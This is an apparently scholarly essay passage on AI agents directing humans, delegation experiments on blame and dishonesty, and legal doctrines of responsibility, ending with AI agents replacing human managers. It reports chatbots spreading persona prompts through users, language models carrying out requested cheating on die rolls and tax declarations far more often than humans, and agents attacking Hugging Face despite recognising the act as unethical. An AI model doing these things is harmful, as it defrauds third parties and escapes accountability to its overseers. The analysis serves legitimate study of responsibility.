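To hold power the way a ruler does, an AI would have to pursue an aim that nobody had given it, and people would have to keep acting on its instructions as those instructions changed. In a large operation, some of those people would also have to direct others. No documented case seems to meet these conditions. Luna's staff have come to work for months, but Andon Labs chose the goal and could dismiss Luna at any time. The person who delivered beer to a convention did only one job, for an agent working for the organisers.

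The closest case to an exception also involves GPT-4o. Adele Lopez's LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collected examples of chatbots that took on mystical personalities during long conversations, often with talk of spirals and awakening. Some of their users posted the chatbots' messages online, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. These people acted repeatedly, recruited others and believed they were helping an AI.

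But public posts don't reveal how much the users themselves had steered the conversations. The pattern could also arise without the AI wanting anything. Chain letters that don't get people to copy them die out, leaving the ones that do, and prompts could spread in the same way. Lopez also found no central AI that could tell all these users to stop one activity and start another, as a ruler could.

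Cases may be lacking partly because AI agents are still unreliable over long periods. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and concluded that AI systems' means of acting have expanded more convincingly than the evidence that they can pursue goals on their own in ways outsiders can verify. Luna fits that description, since it had a bank card, a camera and a staff but forgot its own handbook.

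If an AI hid its role well, there would also be no documented case. Someone who took a $25 job on RentAHuman in February 2026 couldn't tell whether an AI had posted it, let alone whether the AI had an aim of its own. An AI that was secretly directing thousands of people would probably have been discovered by now, but one that had paid a few strangers to run errands might not have been.

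## How delegation changes blame and behaviour

Someone who hires strangers online to do something shabby can hide who he is. A principal who doesn't hide may still escape some of the blame, because observers tend to judge him less harshly when someone else carries out the harm. Delegation can also change what the principal does, since people may have others do what they wouldn't do themselves. Either effect could exist without the other, because observers might be lenient towards principals who behave no worse than anyone else, and principals might behave worse even when nobody is watching.

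### Selling the drug instead of raising its price

In 2005 the pharmaceutical company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the prices. Some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100, although Merck still made the drugs and production costs had not risen. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) based an experiment with 150 people on the case.

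Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9. Others read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then raised the price to $15. Both groups rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The company that raised the price itself averaged 6.85, while the one that sold the rights averaged 5.05, even though patients ended up paying more. A third group compared the two versions and judged selling the rights slightly worse, with an average of 0.94 on a scale from −5 (raising the price directly was worse) to 5 (selling the rights was worse). The same pattern appeared with stories about a property developer with toxic land and an electricity company with a polluting factory.

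A reader who sees only one version can easily notice who raised the price, but has nothing to compare $15 with. Paharia and her colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people offered more for a second-hand music dictionary with 10,000 entries in perfect condition than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, unless they saw both. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but they can compare the numbers when they see both dictionaries. Similarly, $15 looks worse to readers who also see the $9 price.

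The indirect version also did more harm, so the reversal doesn't show that people ignore indirectness when they compare versions. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a price of $9 in every version.

| What the company did | Rating from people who read one version | Rating from people who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
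| Did the same, knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid a firm to sell the drug at the higher price under contract | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read all four versions gave almost the same rating whenever the company clearly knew what would happen. They were more lenient only when its knowledge was unclear, which seems reasonable because a company that doesn't foresee harm is less to blame for it. But people who read a single version were still lenient toward a company that had planned the whole thing and signed a contract for it, showing it about half the leniency that the simple sale received. Only 43 people rated all four versions, so the comparison could have missed some remaining leniency.

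Paharia and her colleagues suspected that people who read about a sale don't stop to ask why the company sold. In another experiment, they suggested to some participants that the company might have sold to avoid bad press. Those who read this before rating the company gave it 5.42, compared with 4.40 from those who read it afterwards and 6.36 for a company that raised the price itself. The suggestion may have made the company look guilty as well as making people think about why it sold, but the result shows that a journalist who asks about motives could undo some of the benefit of delegating.

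### Punishing the person who delegates

Ratings cost nothing, so Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had people pay to punish. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for points worth about $2.40 each. One player, called the dictator, could give everybody 5 points, or give himself and a second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend one point to take up to seven points from the others.

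Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, dictators lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96.

Delegating was also the most profitable choice for the dictator. The second players chose the unfair split 40% of the time, which left him with 9 points less 1.31 in punishment, or 7.69. The rest of the time he got the fair share less a little punishment, or 4.76. He averaged about 5.93 points by delegating, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split himself and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% in a version where nobody could punish. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, but receivers grew no harsher towards dictators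 who delegated.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, used an intermediary with much less freedom. A player with $10 could either split it with a poorer player herself or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who couldn't refuse the price she set. A fourth player then decided how much to take away from her. If she kept all $10, she lost $5.22 on average. If she sold the right for $10, nothing remained to share, so the poorer player also got nothing, but the first player lost only $4.30.

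The effect was stronger in some versions than in others. In a game about taking money rather than keeping it, players who used a third party lost $3.67 instead of $4.08, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Intermediaries can reduce credit as well as blame. In a separate study of charitable giving, Coffman found that people rewarded generosity less when it was indirect. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favours themselves, and these results suggest that both parts of his advice were sound.

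### An error or a fair judgement

Some leniency towards the dictator in Zurich is easy to defend, because the second player could have chosen the fair split and didn't, so he deserves some of the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each player's responsibility by how much his move raised the chance of the unfair split. Based on how people played, that chance was about 39% before anyone moved and 40% after the dictator delegated. The second player then raised it to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so on this measure nearly all the responsibility is his.

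But the dictator could have reduced the chance to zero by choosing the fair split himself. Starting from zero, he added 40 percentage points and the second player added 60. The dictator received about a quarter of the punishment the receivers gave the two men, a share that lies between these answers. So the receivers' judgement wasn't obviously wrong, though it was generous to him.

In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. If the die chose that split, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing it himself. The smaller penalty may be reasonable even though a die can't be guilty of anything, because rolling it gave the receivers a 60% chance of a fair share, which is kinder than giving them no chance.

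Better evidence of an error comes from games in which the intermediary couldn't have made the outcome fair. Coffman's intermediary had nothing left to share after paying $10, but the seller still lost 18% less than if she had kept the money. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let an intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Observers still punished the dictator less, and the intermediary more, than if the dictator had chosen directly.

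Receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment were also reluctant to blame dictators who had only one way to get an unfair split. When the dictator could only choose the fair split or delegate, delegating was his least fair option. But if he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, he lost only 1.53 points, not clearly more than the 1.31 he lost in the original game.

These results suggest that observers are right to blame an intermediary who had a choice, but wrong to take so much blame off the principal. Blaming the intermediary more doesn't require blaming the principal less. A gangster who hires a killer is no less guilty of murder because the killer is guilty too.

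Acting through someone else doesn't always help the principal. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce some of the unfair decisions. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced the decision. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. In any case, someone who only announces a decision hasn't made it, so recipients have little reason to blame the decision maker less.

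A principal can also lose goodwill by delegating. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had left the lending decision to another person, and less likely still if an algorithm had made it. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. Lenders were nevertheless more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

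Most of these games involve anonymous strangers, one intermediary and small sums. The unfair split in Zurich was worth less than $10 extra to the dictator. The observers also knew who had decided what. Observers of a large organisation often don't, which could make them even more lenient towards the person at the top. But they may know enough about that person to suspect their motives, as the public did when Richard Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. The games also don't show whether four intermediaries protect a principal more than one does.

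### Hiring people who don't need to be asked

The option to delegate hardly changed what the receivers in Zurich got. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups got the unfair split if the dictator had to choose himself, and 39% did if he could delegate. Delegating let the dictator avoid blame without making the outcome worse, partly because he couldn't pick his intermediary and most intermediaries were fair.

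Principals can do much more harm if they can choose whom they hire. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired intermediaries to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when intermediaries decided, and in many cases they got close to nothing.

This can happen without anybody giving a selfish order. Suppose a principal has $10 to share with a recipient in each round and can hire any of three intermediaries. Left to themselves, they would give the recipient $4, $2 and nothing. She tries all three and, judging only by how much money she has left, goes back to the one who gave nothing. The other two get no more work unless they become less generous, and if they do, they can tell themselves that this is what she wants.

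Bartling and Fischbacher give a similar summary of the explanation: the principal feels less responsible, and the intermediary feels he is only carrying out orders. Milgram's participants likewise continued further with the shocks when somebody else pressed the switches. An investigator would find no order to be selfish, because the principal communicated her wishes through her choice of whom to hire. A company may be doing the same thing when it keeps renewing its cheapest supplier's contract without ever asking how the supplier keeps its prices so low.

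Delegation doesn't always reduce sharing, though. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to delegate. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than intermediaries did. Perhaps the most selfish people don't mind choosing selfishly themselves, and delegation appeals more to people who want the money but would be uncomfortable taking it.

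Paharia and her colleagues also tested whether indirectness changes what people say they would do. They asked some participants how likely they would be to hire a cleaner for $7 an hour, when the minimum wage was $8, and asked others about hiring a cleaning firm for $6.50 an hour. The average likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.05 for the cleaner and 3.61 for the firm, although the firm's cleaner would have earned less. The difference could be due to chance, and the choice was hypothetical. People who saw both offers preferred to hire the cleaner directly.

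### Letting a machine work out how to cheat

A principal who delegates to an AI can also get dishonest results without explicitly asking for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of cheating in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

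Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | State which false number to report | About 75% |
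| Chose a set of examples to train the program | Pick examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | Turn the dial towards profit | About 15% |

Köbis and his colleagues argue that people care about seeing themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly deny that he is lying, but someone who turns a dial towards profit lets the program produce the false report. In a second experiment, with 801 people, about half of those given the choice delegated, whichever kind of instruction they had to give. Their figures were very similar to those in the first experiment.

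The 15% honesty rate probably makes deliberate cheating look more common than it was. The dial had seven settings, and only the one for maximum accuracy counted as honest, so someone who chose at random had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Vague goals do seem to have made people more willing to profit from false reports, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

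Vague goals can work the same way with human intermediaries, as Hitler's did with his regional party chiefs. But the experiments didn't have principals use a dial to set goals for people, so they can't show whether a vague goal tempts principals more when a machine will carry it out.

The researchers compared people and machines when principals wrote instructions in ordinary language. By their own account, principals asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they didn't clearly ask machines for more of it than they asked of people. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare 83% of the income on average and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically clear difference.

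The larger difference was in how the intermediaries behaved. When principals asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI systems (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. So if the same principals sent the same requests to machines instead of people, more than twice as many would be carried out in full, even though the principals were no less honest.

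In the tax results, when principals asked intermediaries to declare no income, 35% of the people and 35% of the machines declared all of it anyway. Another 39% of the people declared part of it, compared with 4% of the machines. Human intermediaries often softened a dishonest instruction without rejecting it. A principal would ordinarily count that as control loss, though the Red Cross would not.

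Principals also preferred dishonest intermediaries, whether people or machines, when they could see how those intermediaries had reported die rolls in the past. They were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This kind of selection could have left Hamman's recipients with almost nothing, and machines would make it easier because a principal can copy the one he likes and use it for every job.

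Köbis and his colleagues tried to reduce the cheating by adding reminders to the AI systems' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message, reduced cheating much more than a general appeal to fairness and integrity. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the reminders.

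The compliance rates may be out of date, because newer models had replaced all four by late 2026. The stakes were also tiny, and an AI that misreports a die roll for 25 cents might refuse to falsify a company's accounts. But the far more capable agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went along with something they recognised as unethical.

People may be less eager to delegate than these results suggest. After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both people and machines, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves next time. The researchers therefore suggest that software should always let people do a task themselves, and perhaps make that the default. They also advise against controls like the dial, which make it easy to claim not to have known how the machine would interpret an instruction.

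## Who is responsible in a chain of people

A principal who gives vague instructions can often say truthfully that he didn't know what his intermediaries would do. When courts decide whether this excuses him, they consider what he knew, but also whether he could have stopped the harm and whether stopping it was his job.

### A courier with stolen watches

Suppose an executive at a delivery company tells a manager to have a parcel taken across London, and the manager sends a courier. The parcel contains stolen watches. In English law, a person who handles stolen goods commits a crime only if they act dishonestly and know or believe that the goods are stolen, so each person's guilt depends on their own state of mind.

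| Who knows that the watches are stolen | Who is guilty of a crime |
|---|---|
| Only the executive | The executive, who used the other two as innocent agents |
| The executive and the courier | Both of them |
| All three | All three |
| Only the manager | The manager, who used the courier as an innocent agent |
| Only the courier | The courier |
| Nobody | Nobody |

An innocent agent is someone who carries out another person's crime without the knowledge or capacity that would make him guilty. The law treats that other person as if he had committed the crime himself. The rule can apply even when several people are involved in carrying out the crime. In 1840 an English court convicted Catherine Michael of murdering her baby. She had given a nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said that it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece,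 where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Neither the nurse nor her son knew what the bottle held, and the nurse hadn't followed Michael's instructions, but the baby died as Michael had intended.

If the courier knows about the watches, he is making his own choice to commit a crime, and the executive becomes his accomplice. (Criminal lawyers call the person who carries out the crime the "principal", but "perpetrator" is clearer here.) In England, anyone who helps or encourages a serious crime is liable to the same trial and punishment as the perpetrator, under an Act of 1861 quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021). Kaiserman thinks the law should abandon accomplice liability.

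An accomplice must intend to help or encourage the crime. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that foreseeing a crime isn't enough, although a jury may treat foresight as evidence of intention. A manager who vaguely suspects one of his couriers is therefore probably not an accomplice. The executive who knowingly sent the parcel has no such defence. He may also be a perpetrator, because the offence of handling stolen goods includes arranging to help move them.

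### Making the employer pay

If only the manager knows, the executive has committed no crime, but the owner of the watches may still want compensation from the company. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In a 1912 case, a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing over her two cottages to him. His firm neither knew about the fraud nor gained from it, but the House of Lords made the firm pay because it had put him in charge of such business.

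An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. An employee of the supermarket Morrisons leaked the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a private vendetta. Employers also usually aren't liable for wrongs committed by independent contractors. If the courier runs his own business and only he knows about the watches, the delivery company will probably owe their owner nothing. A company can therefore reduce its liability by hiring contractors instead of staff, though it gives up some control over how they work.

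Vicarious liability falls on the employer, which in this example is the company. The executive loses money only if he owns shares in it.

### Rats in a warehouse

Now suppose the company is American, the parcel holds food contaminated by rats, and nobody in the chain knows. The executive could still be guilty of a crime. Under the "responsible corporate officer" rule, US courts can convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain dangers to the public but didn't.

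The leading case concerns John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rats and mice in a Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, it was cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated. Park said that he had checked that the local vice president was dealing with the problem, and that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

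The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Burger wrote that managers in Park's position have a duty to seek out and correct violations, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. The law doesn't require the impossible, so a manager can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he offers evidence for this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't.

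Park's defence was that he had relied on "dependable subordinates", but the Philadelphia letter undermined it. The letter had warned him that his system was failing, and mostly the same people were responsible for hygiene in Baltimore. Burger added in a footnote that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean, so responsibility for a large organisation is at best a partial excuse.

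Three judges dissented. They accepted that a careless manager could be guilty without knowing about the rats. But the trial judge had told the jury to convict Park if he had a "responsible relation" to the situation, without explaining what that meant. The dissenters believed this amounted to telling jurors to find him guilty if they thought he was guilty.

Park's fine was trivial, but the statute allowed up to a year in prison for a first offence. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors didn't claim that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which discourages prosecutors from bringing criminal charges for regulatory violations when the accused didn't know he was breaking the law. According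 to the National Law Review, the order may weaken enforcement of the Park rule. But the order deals with regulations, whereas Park violated a statute, and a president can't overturn a Supreme Court decision by order.

### Generals and their troops

Armies have a similar rule, called command responsibility. Superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The modern doctrine is usually traced to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American forces landed. In early 1945 Japanese forces in Manila, most of them naval troops, killed tens of thousands of civilians. Yamashita was in the mountains. He said he had wanted the city evacuated, had lost contact with many units, and hadn't known of the massacres.

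An American military commission sentenced Yamashita to death in December 1945 for failing to control his troops. It never made clear whether he had known about the killings or only should have known. When the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and were now blaming him for losing control.

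Later courts required more proof. In 1998 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior must have "effective control", the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has the same requirement. Under the article, as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba* in the International Law Reports, a commander is liable if he "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power". He can meet this duty by preventing the crimes, repressing them, or referring them to authorities who can investigate.

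Jean-Pierre Bemba's case tested the limits of this rule. Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese rebel movement, and in October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba set up inquiries, but the trial judges thought them grossly inadequate. In one, investigators questioned people while armed MLC soldiers moved among them. In 2016 the judges convicted Bemba and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

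In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. They held that a commander can't be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do (ICC, 2018). He may weigh the military cost of each measure and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. A court must identify what he should have done at the time, not just list with hindsight what he might have tried.

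The majority found seven errors in the trial judges' reasoning, according to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018). The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose investigators depended on a foreign government. They had held Bemba's wish to protect his troops' reputation against him, although a measure can work whatever its motive. They had also faulted him for inquiries that other people carried out badly. Control loss, which Williamson's model treats as a disadvantage for the person at the top, helped Bemba in court.

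The two dissenting judges replied that Bemba hadn't identified any investigation he had tried and found impossible. The trial judges had found that he controlled the MLC's money, could set up courts martial, and eventually ordered the troops home, which suggests he did have power. The majority expressed concerns about whether he had effective control and knew of the crimes, but left both points undecided. The acquittal therefore establishes that a court must examine what distance prevented a commander from doing, but not that distance excuses him.

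Lawyers still disagree about whether the majority asked too little of him. One contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 call for high expectations, and that the majority "placed the bar quite low". A comment on ICC Forum defends the ruling as fairer to African commanders who face unusual practical difficulties. That defence is reasonable for a commander who tries and fails, but weaker for one who could have kept his soldiers at home.

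### Crimes committed through an organisation

Command responsibility punishes leaders for failing to act, but some leaders order the crimes. In 1962 West Germany's Federal Court tried Bohdan Stashynsky, a KGB assassin who had killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich. It convicted him only as an accomplice, because the judges regarded the Soviet officials who had sent him as the real murderers, and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

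In 1963, partly with the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in mind, the German jurist Claus Roxin argued that both a killer and the leader who ordered the killing can be perpetrators. The killer is a perpetrator because he knowingly does the killing. The leader is one because he controls an organisation that will carry out his order whoever receives it. Roxin set three main conditions for holding the leader responsible in this way: he has power to give orders within the organisation, the organisation operates outside the law, and its members are replaceable, so that if one refuses, another will carry out the killing.

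The executive and his courier don't meet these conditions. If the courier refuses, the executive may have to look for another criminal, and he may not find one. He has persuaded somebody to commit a crime, whereas the leader of a death squad can be almost sure of the result. Major Trapp's battalion at Józefów, where the shooting went on after some men stepped out, is much closer to what Roxin had in mind.

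In 1994 Germany's Federal Court used the theory against members of East Germany's National Defence Council, over the killing of people who tried to cross the border. Peru's Supreme Court used it in 2009 against the former president Alberto Fujimori. The Colina Group, a death squad drawn from army intelligence, had killed 25 people in two massacres in 1991 and 1992. The court had no written order from Fujimori, but it inferred his control from the way the state and its intelligence service worked, and sentenced him to 25 years. The theory is harder to apply to the Colina Group because it was a small team of trained men, who may not have been easy to replace.

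At the ICC, prosecutors used a version of Roxin's theory against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. In 2014 two of the three trial judges found no proof that his fighters carried out orders automatically. They convicted him instead as an accessory, for helping to arm the attackers, and the court sentenced him to 12 years. The third judge objected that her colleagues had changed the basis of the case after the evidence had closed. The theory thus fits a disciplined state better than a loose militia, and a leader whose men often ignore him is harder to convict as a perpetrator.

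### When everyone did a little

Large organisations can also cause harm that no single person ordered. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Suppose a dangerous ferry can sail if three of five inspectors approve it, all five do, and passengers drown. Each inspector can truthfully say that the ferry would have sailed without his approval. If that excuses each of them, then none of them is responsible for the deaths.

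Thompson argued that we should judge each official by what he contributed and whether he acted knowingly and freely. He rejected blaming only the minister in charge, because that ignores what the inspectors did. He also rejected blaming the whole department, because that treats the one who protested the same as those who didn't care. In his view, an official who helps cause a harm can't escape responsibility just because somebody else would have done the same.

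It is harder to explain why an accomplice is responsible when his help made no difference. Suppose a man lends a burglar a crowbar, and the burglar uses it but could easily have got in without it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can share responsibility for an outcome even if they made no difference to it. His example was the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that one crew's absence would hardly have mattered. Kutz holds the airmen accountable because they intentionally took part in a joint project.

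The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that accomplices always make a causal difference, but do so through what the perpetrator does. His *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), part of a debate with the criminal law theorist Michael Moore, argues that accomplices' causal contributions vary in kind and that Moore's account fails to allow for this. On Gardner's view, a man who lends a burglar a crowbar contributes to the burglary that actually happens. He can't cancel that contribution by pointing to the burglary that would have happened otherwise, unless he lent the crowbar to prevent it. Nor can an arms dealer cancel his by saying that someone else would have made the sale, since preventing a rival's sale wasn't why he sold the weapons.

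Kutz could reply that there is one burglary either way, so the lender is at fault because he joined in. The two views differ about someone who joins in but contributes nothing. If a second courier sets out to help move the watches but his van breaks down, Kutz can still count him as part of the scheme. On Gardner's view, he only tried to be an accomplice, which may be wrong but isn't the same as being one. Both views condemn a person who does the job even if he was replaceable, so the first courier can't excuse himself by saying that the company had twenty others.

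### Why blame needn't add up to 100%

If the stolen watches are worth £10,000, a court can divide the bill between the executive and the courier, because the owner should receive £10,000 only once. Guilt doesn't have to be divided this way. If it were a fixed amount shared equally, the executive could make himself less guilty by corrupting more people. Adding two managers who knew about the theft would cut his share from a half to a quarter.

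On Gardner's account, the executive answers for sending the courier, and the courier answers for making the delivery. These are different acts, so blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame the other deserves. Yet people in experiments often blame a principal less for acting through an intermediary, as if the two had to share a fixed amount of blame. The German judges did something similar for Stashynsky when they assigned most of the blame to Moscow.

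People who are each fully responsible for a crime can deserve different punishments. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted shooting about 70 people after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said he had refused at first, until his superiors told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. The Yugoslavia tribunal held by three votes to two that such a threat can't fully excuse killing innocent people, but it sentenced him to only five years in prison. The threat made him less blameworthy, whether or not the court ever caught his commanders. A leader may deserve more punishment than the people who obey him because he started the crime, faced no threat and could have stopped all of them at once.

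### Leaders who prefer not to know

All these doctrines except vicarious liability ask what the leader knew or what he had the power to do, and most ask both.

| Doctrine | What the leader must have known | What power he must have had |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | The facts that make the act a crime | Enough influence to get the innocent person to act |
| Accomplice liability | The essential facts, with an intention to help or encourage | None beyond helping or encouraging |
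| Vicarious liability | Nothing | None in the particular case, but he must be the employer |
| Responsible corporate officer | Nothing | Authority to prevent or correct the violation |
| Command responsibility, military | What he knew or should have known | Effective control |
| Command responsibility, civilian | What he knew, or clear information he consciously disregarded | Effective control |
| Roxin's theory | The crime he is ordering | Command of an organisation that will carry it out |

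Where guilt depends on knowledge, a leader has a reason not to ask. The executive might tell his manager never to mention what is in the parcels, and the manager might gladly agree. But courts can treat deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, as knowledge. In a 2011 US patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning of it. English courts are more cautious about stolen goods. A jury may infer that the executive knew because he deliberately avoided finding out, but suspicion alone isn't enough.

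A rule against deliberate ignorance covers an executive who stops his manager from telling him something, but not one who suspects nothing because his managers have learned by themselves to keep bad news from him. He can be held responsible only under a duty to supervise, such as the Park rule or a "should have known" standard. Even under that duty, ignorance still helps an executive somewhat. The FDA's letter about Philadelphia did much to defeat Park's defence that he trusted his staff, and a president who had received no letter would have found that defence easier to make.

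The UK's Bribery Act 2010 changes the incentive more directly. If someone working for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The company can't defend itself by pleading ignorance, so its best defence is a record of having checked. But this offence applies to the company, and a fine may cost the executive very little.

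## Who is responsible when an AI is in the chain

An executive who doesn't want to know what his company delivers could give the manager's job to an AI agent. Suppose he tells the agent to keep the company's couriers busy, and it accepts a parcel of stolen watches and hires someone to deliver it. The executive and the courier can both truthfully say they knew nothing about the watches, and the police can't arrest the agent because it is software.

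### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harms where no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility, often because no one could foresee or control what a machine did. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict what it will do. A machine that learns may do things that neither could have predicted, so Matthias thought they could not be held responsible for those things. He thought society would have to either accept the gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

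The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a more exact definition from Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap exists when something that can act but can't bear responsibility does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. A dog biting a stranger can meet this definition, so responsibility gaps existed before AI.

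Himmelreich himself rejects the argument that autonomous weapons create gaps. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) he argues that commanders have control over whether such weapons cause harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. List also thinks unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anybody. A man who fires a gun into the air above a crowd can't predict whom the bullet will hit, but he chose to take the risk.

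This reply works best when the people involved were careless. Suppose a careful company hires a manager who seems honest but turns out to be a thief. Even if the company is blameless, the thief is to blame. If an equally careful company uses an AI agent that does the same thing, there may be nobody to blame. It is hard to avoid comparing the agent with the dishonest manager when it has chosen a courier, given him a false reason for the job and paid him. Critics can call the loss an accident, like one caused by faulty brakes, though brakes can't do any of these things.

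### An AI in the manager's place

In the courier example, replacing the manager with an AI agent changes less than the executive might hope.

| Who knows that the watches are stolen | Who is guilty if the manager is a person | Who is guilty if the manager is an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the executive | The executive | The executive |
| The executive and the courier | Both | Both |
| All three | All three | The executive and the courier |
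| Only the manager | The manager | Nobody |
| Only the courier | The courier | The courier |
| Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The agent can't be guilty of handling stolen goods, even if it has an email on file showing where the watches came from, because English criminal law convicts only people and organisations with legal personality. The offence also requires dishonesty, so if only the manager knew the watches were stolen, replacing the manager with the agent leaves nobody guilty, though an executive who knows is still as guilty as before.

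Legal doctrines that depend on the leader's own position carry over best when an AI replaces a human subordinate. Under the Park rule, a US court could convict a food executive who let an AI run a rat-infested warehouse, because the rule depends on his power to prevent the violation. An executive who switches off an AI's reports because he strongly suspects they will reveal wrongdoing is wilfully blind, just as he would be if he silenced a human manager.

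Doctrines that depend on a subordinate's wrongdoing are harder to apply when the subordinate is an AI. Vicarious liability doesn't apply because an AI agent is not an employee and can't commit a wrong in law. Command responsibility requires subordinates to have committed crimes, so it could cover soldiers who took orders from an AI but not acts by the AI alone. The UK's Bribery Act makes a company liable when a "person" working for it pays a bribe, so it might not cover a bribe that an AI agent arranged by itself.

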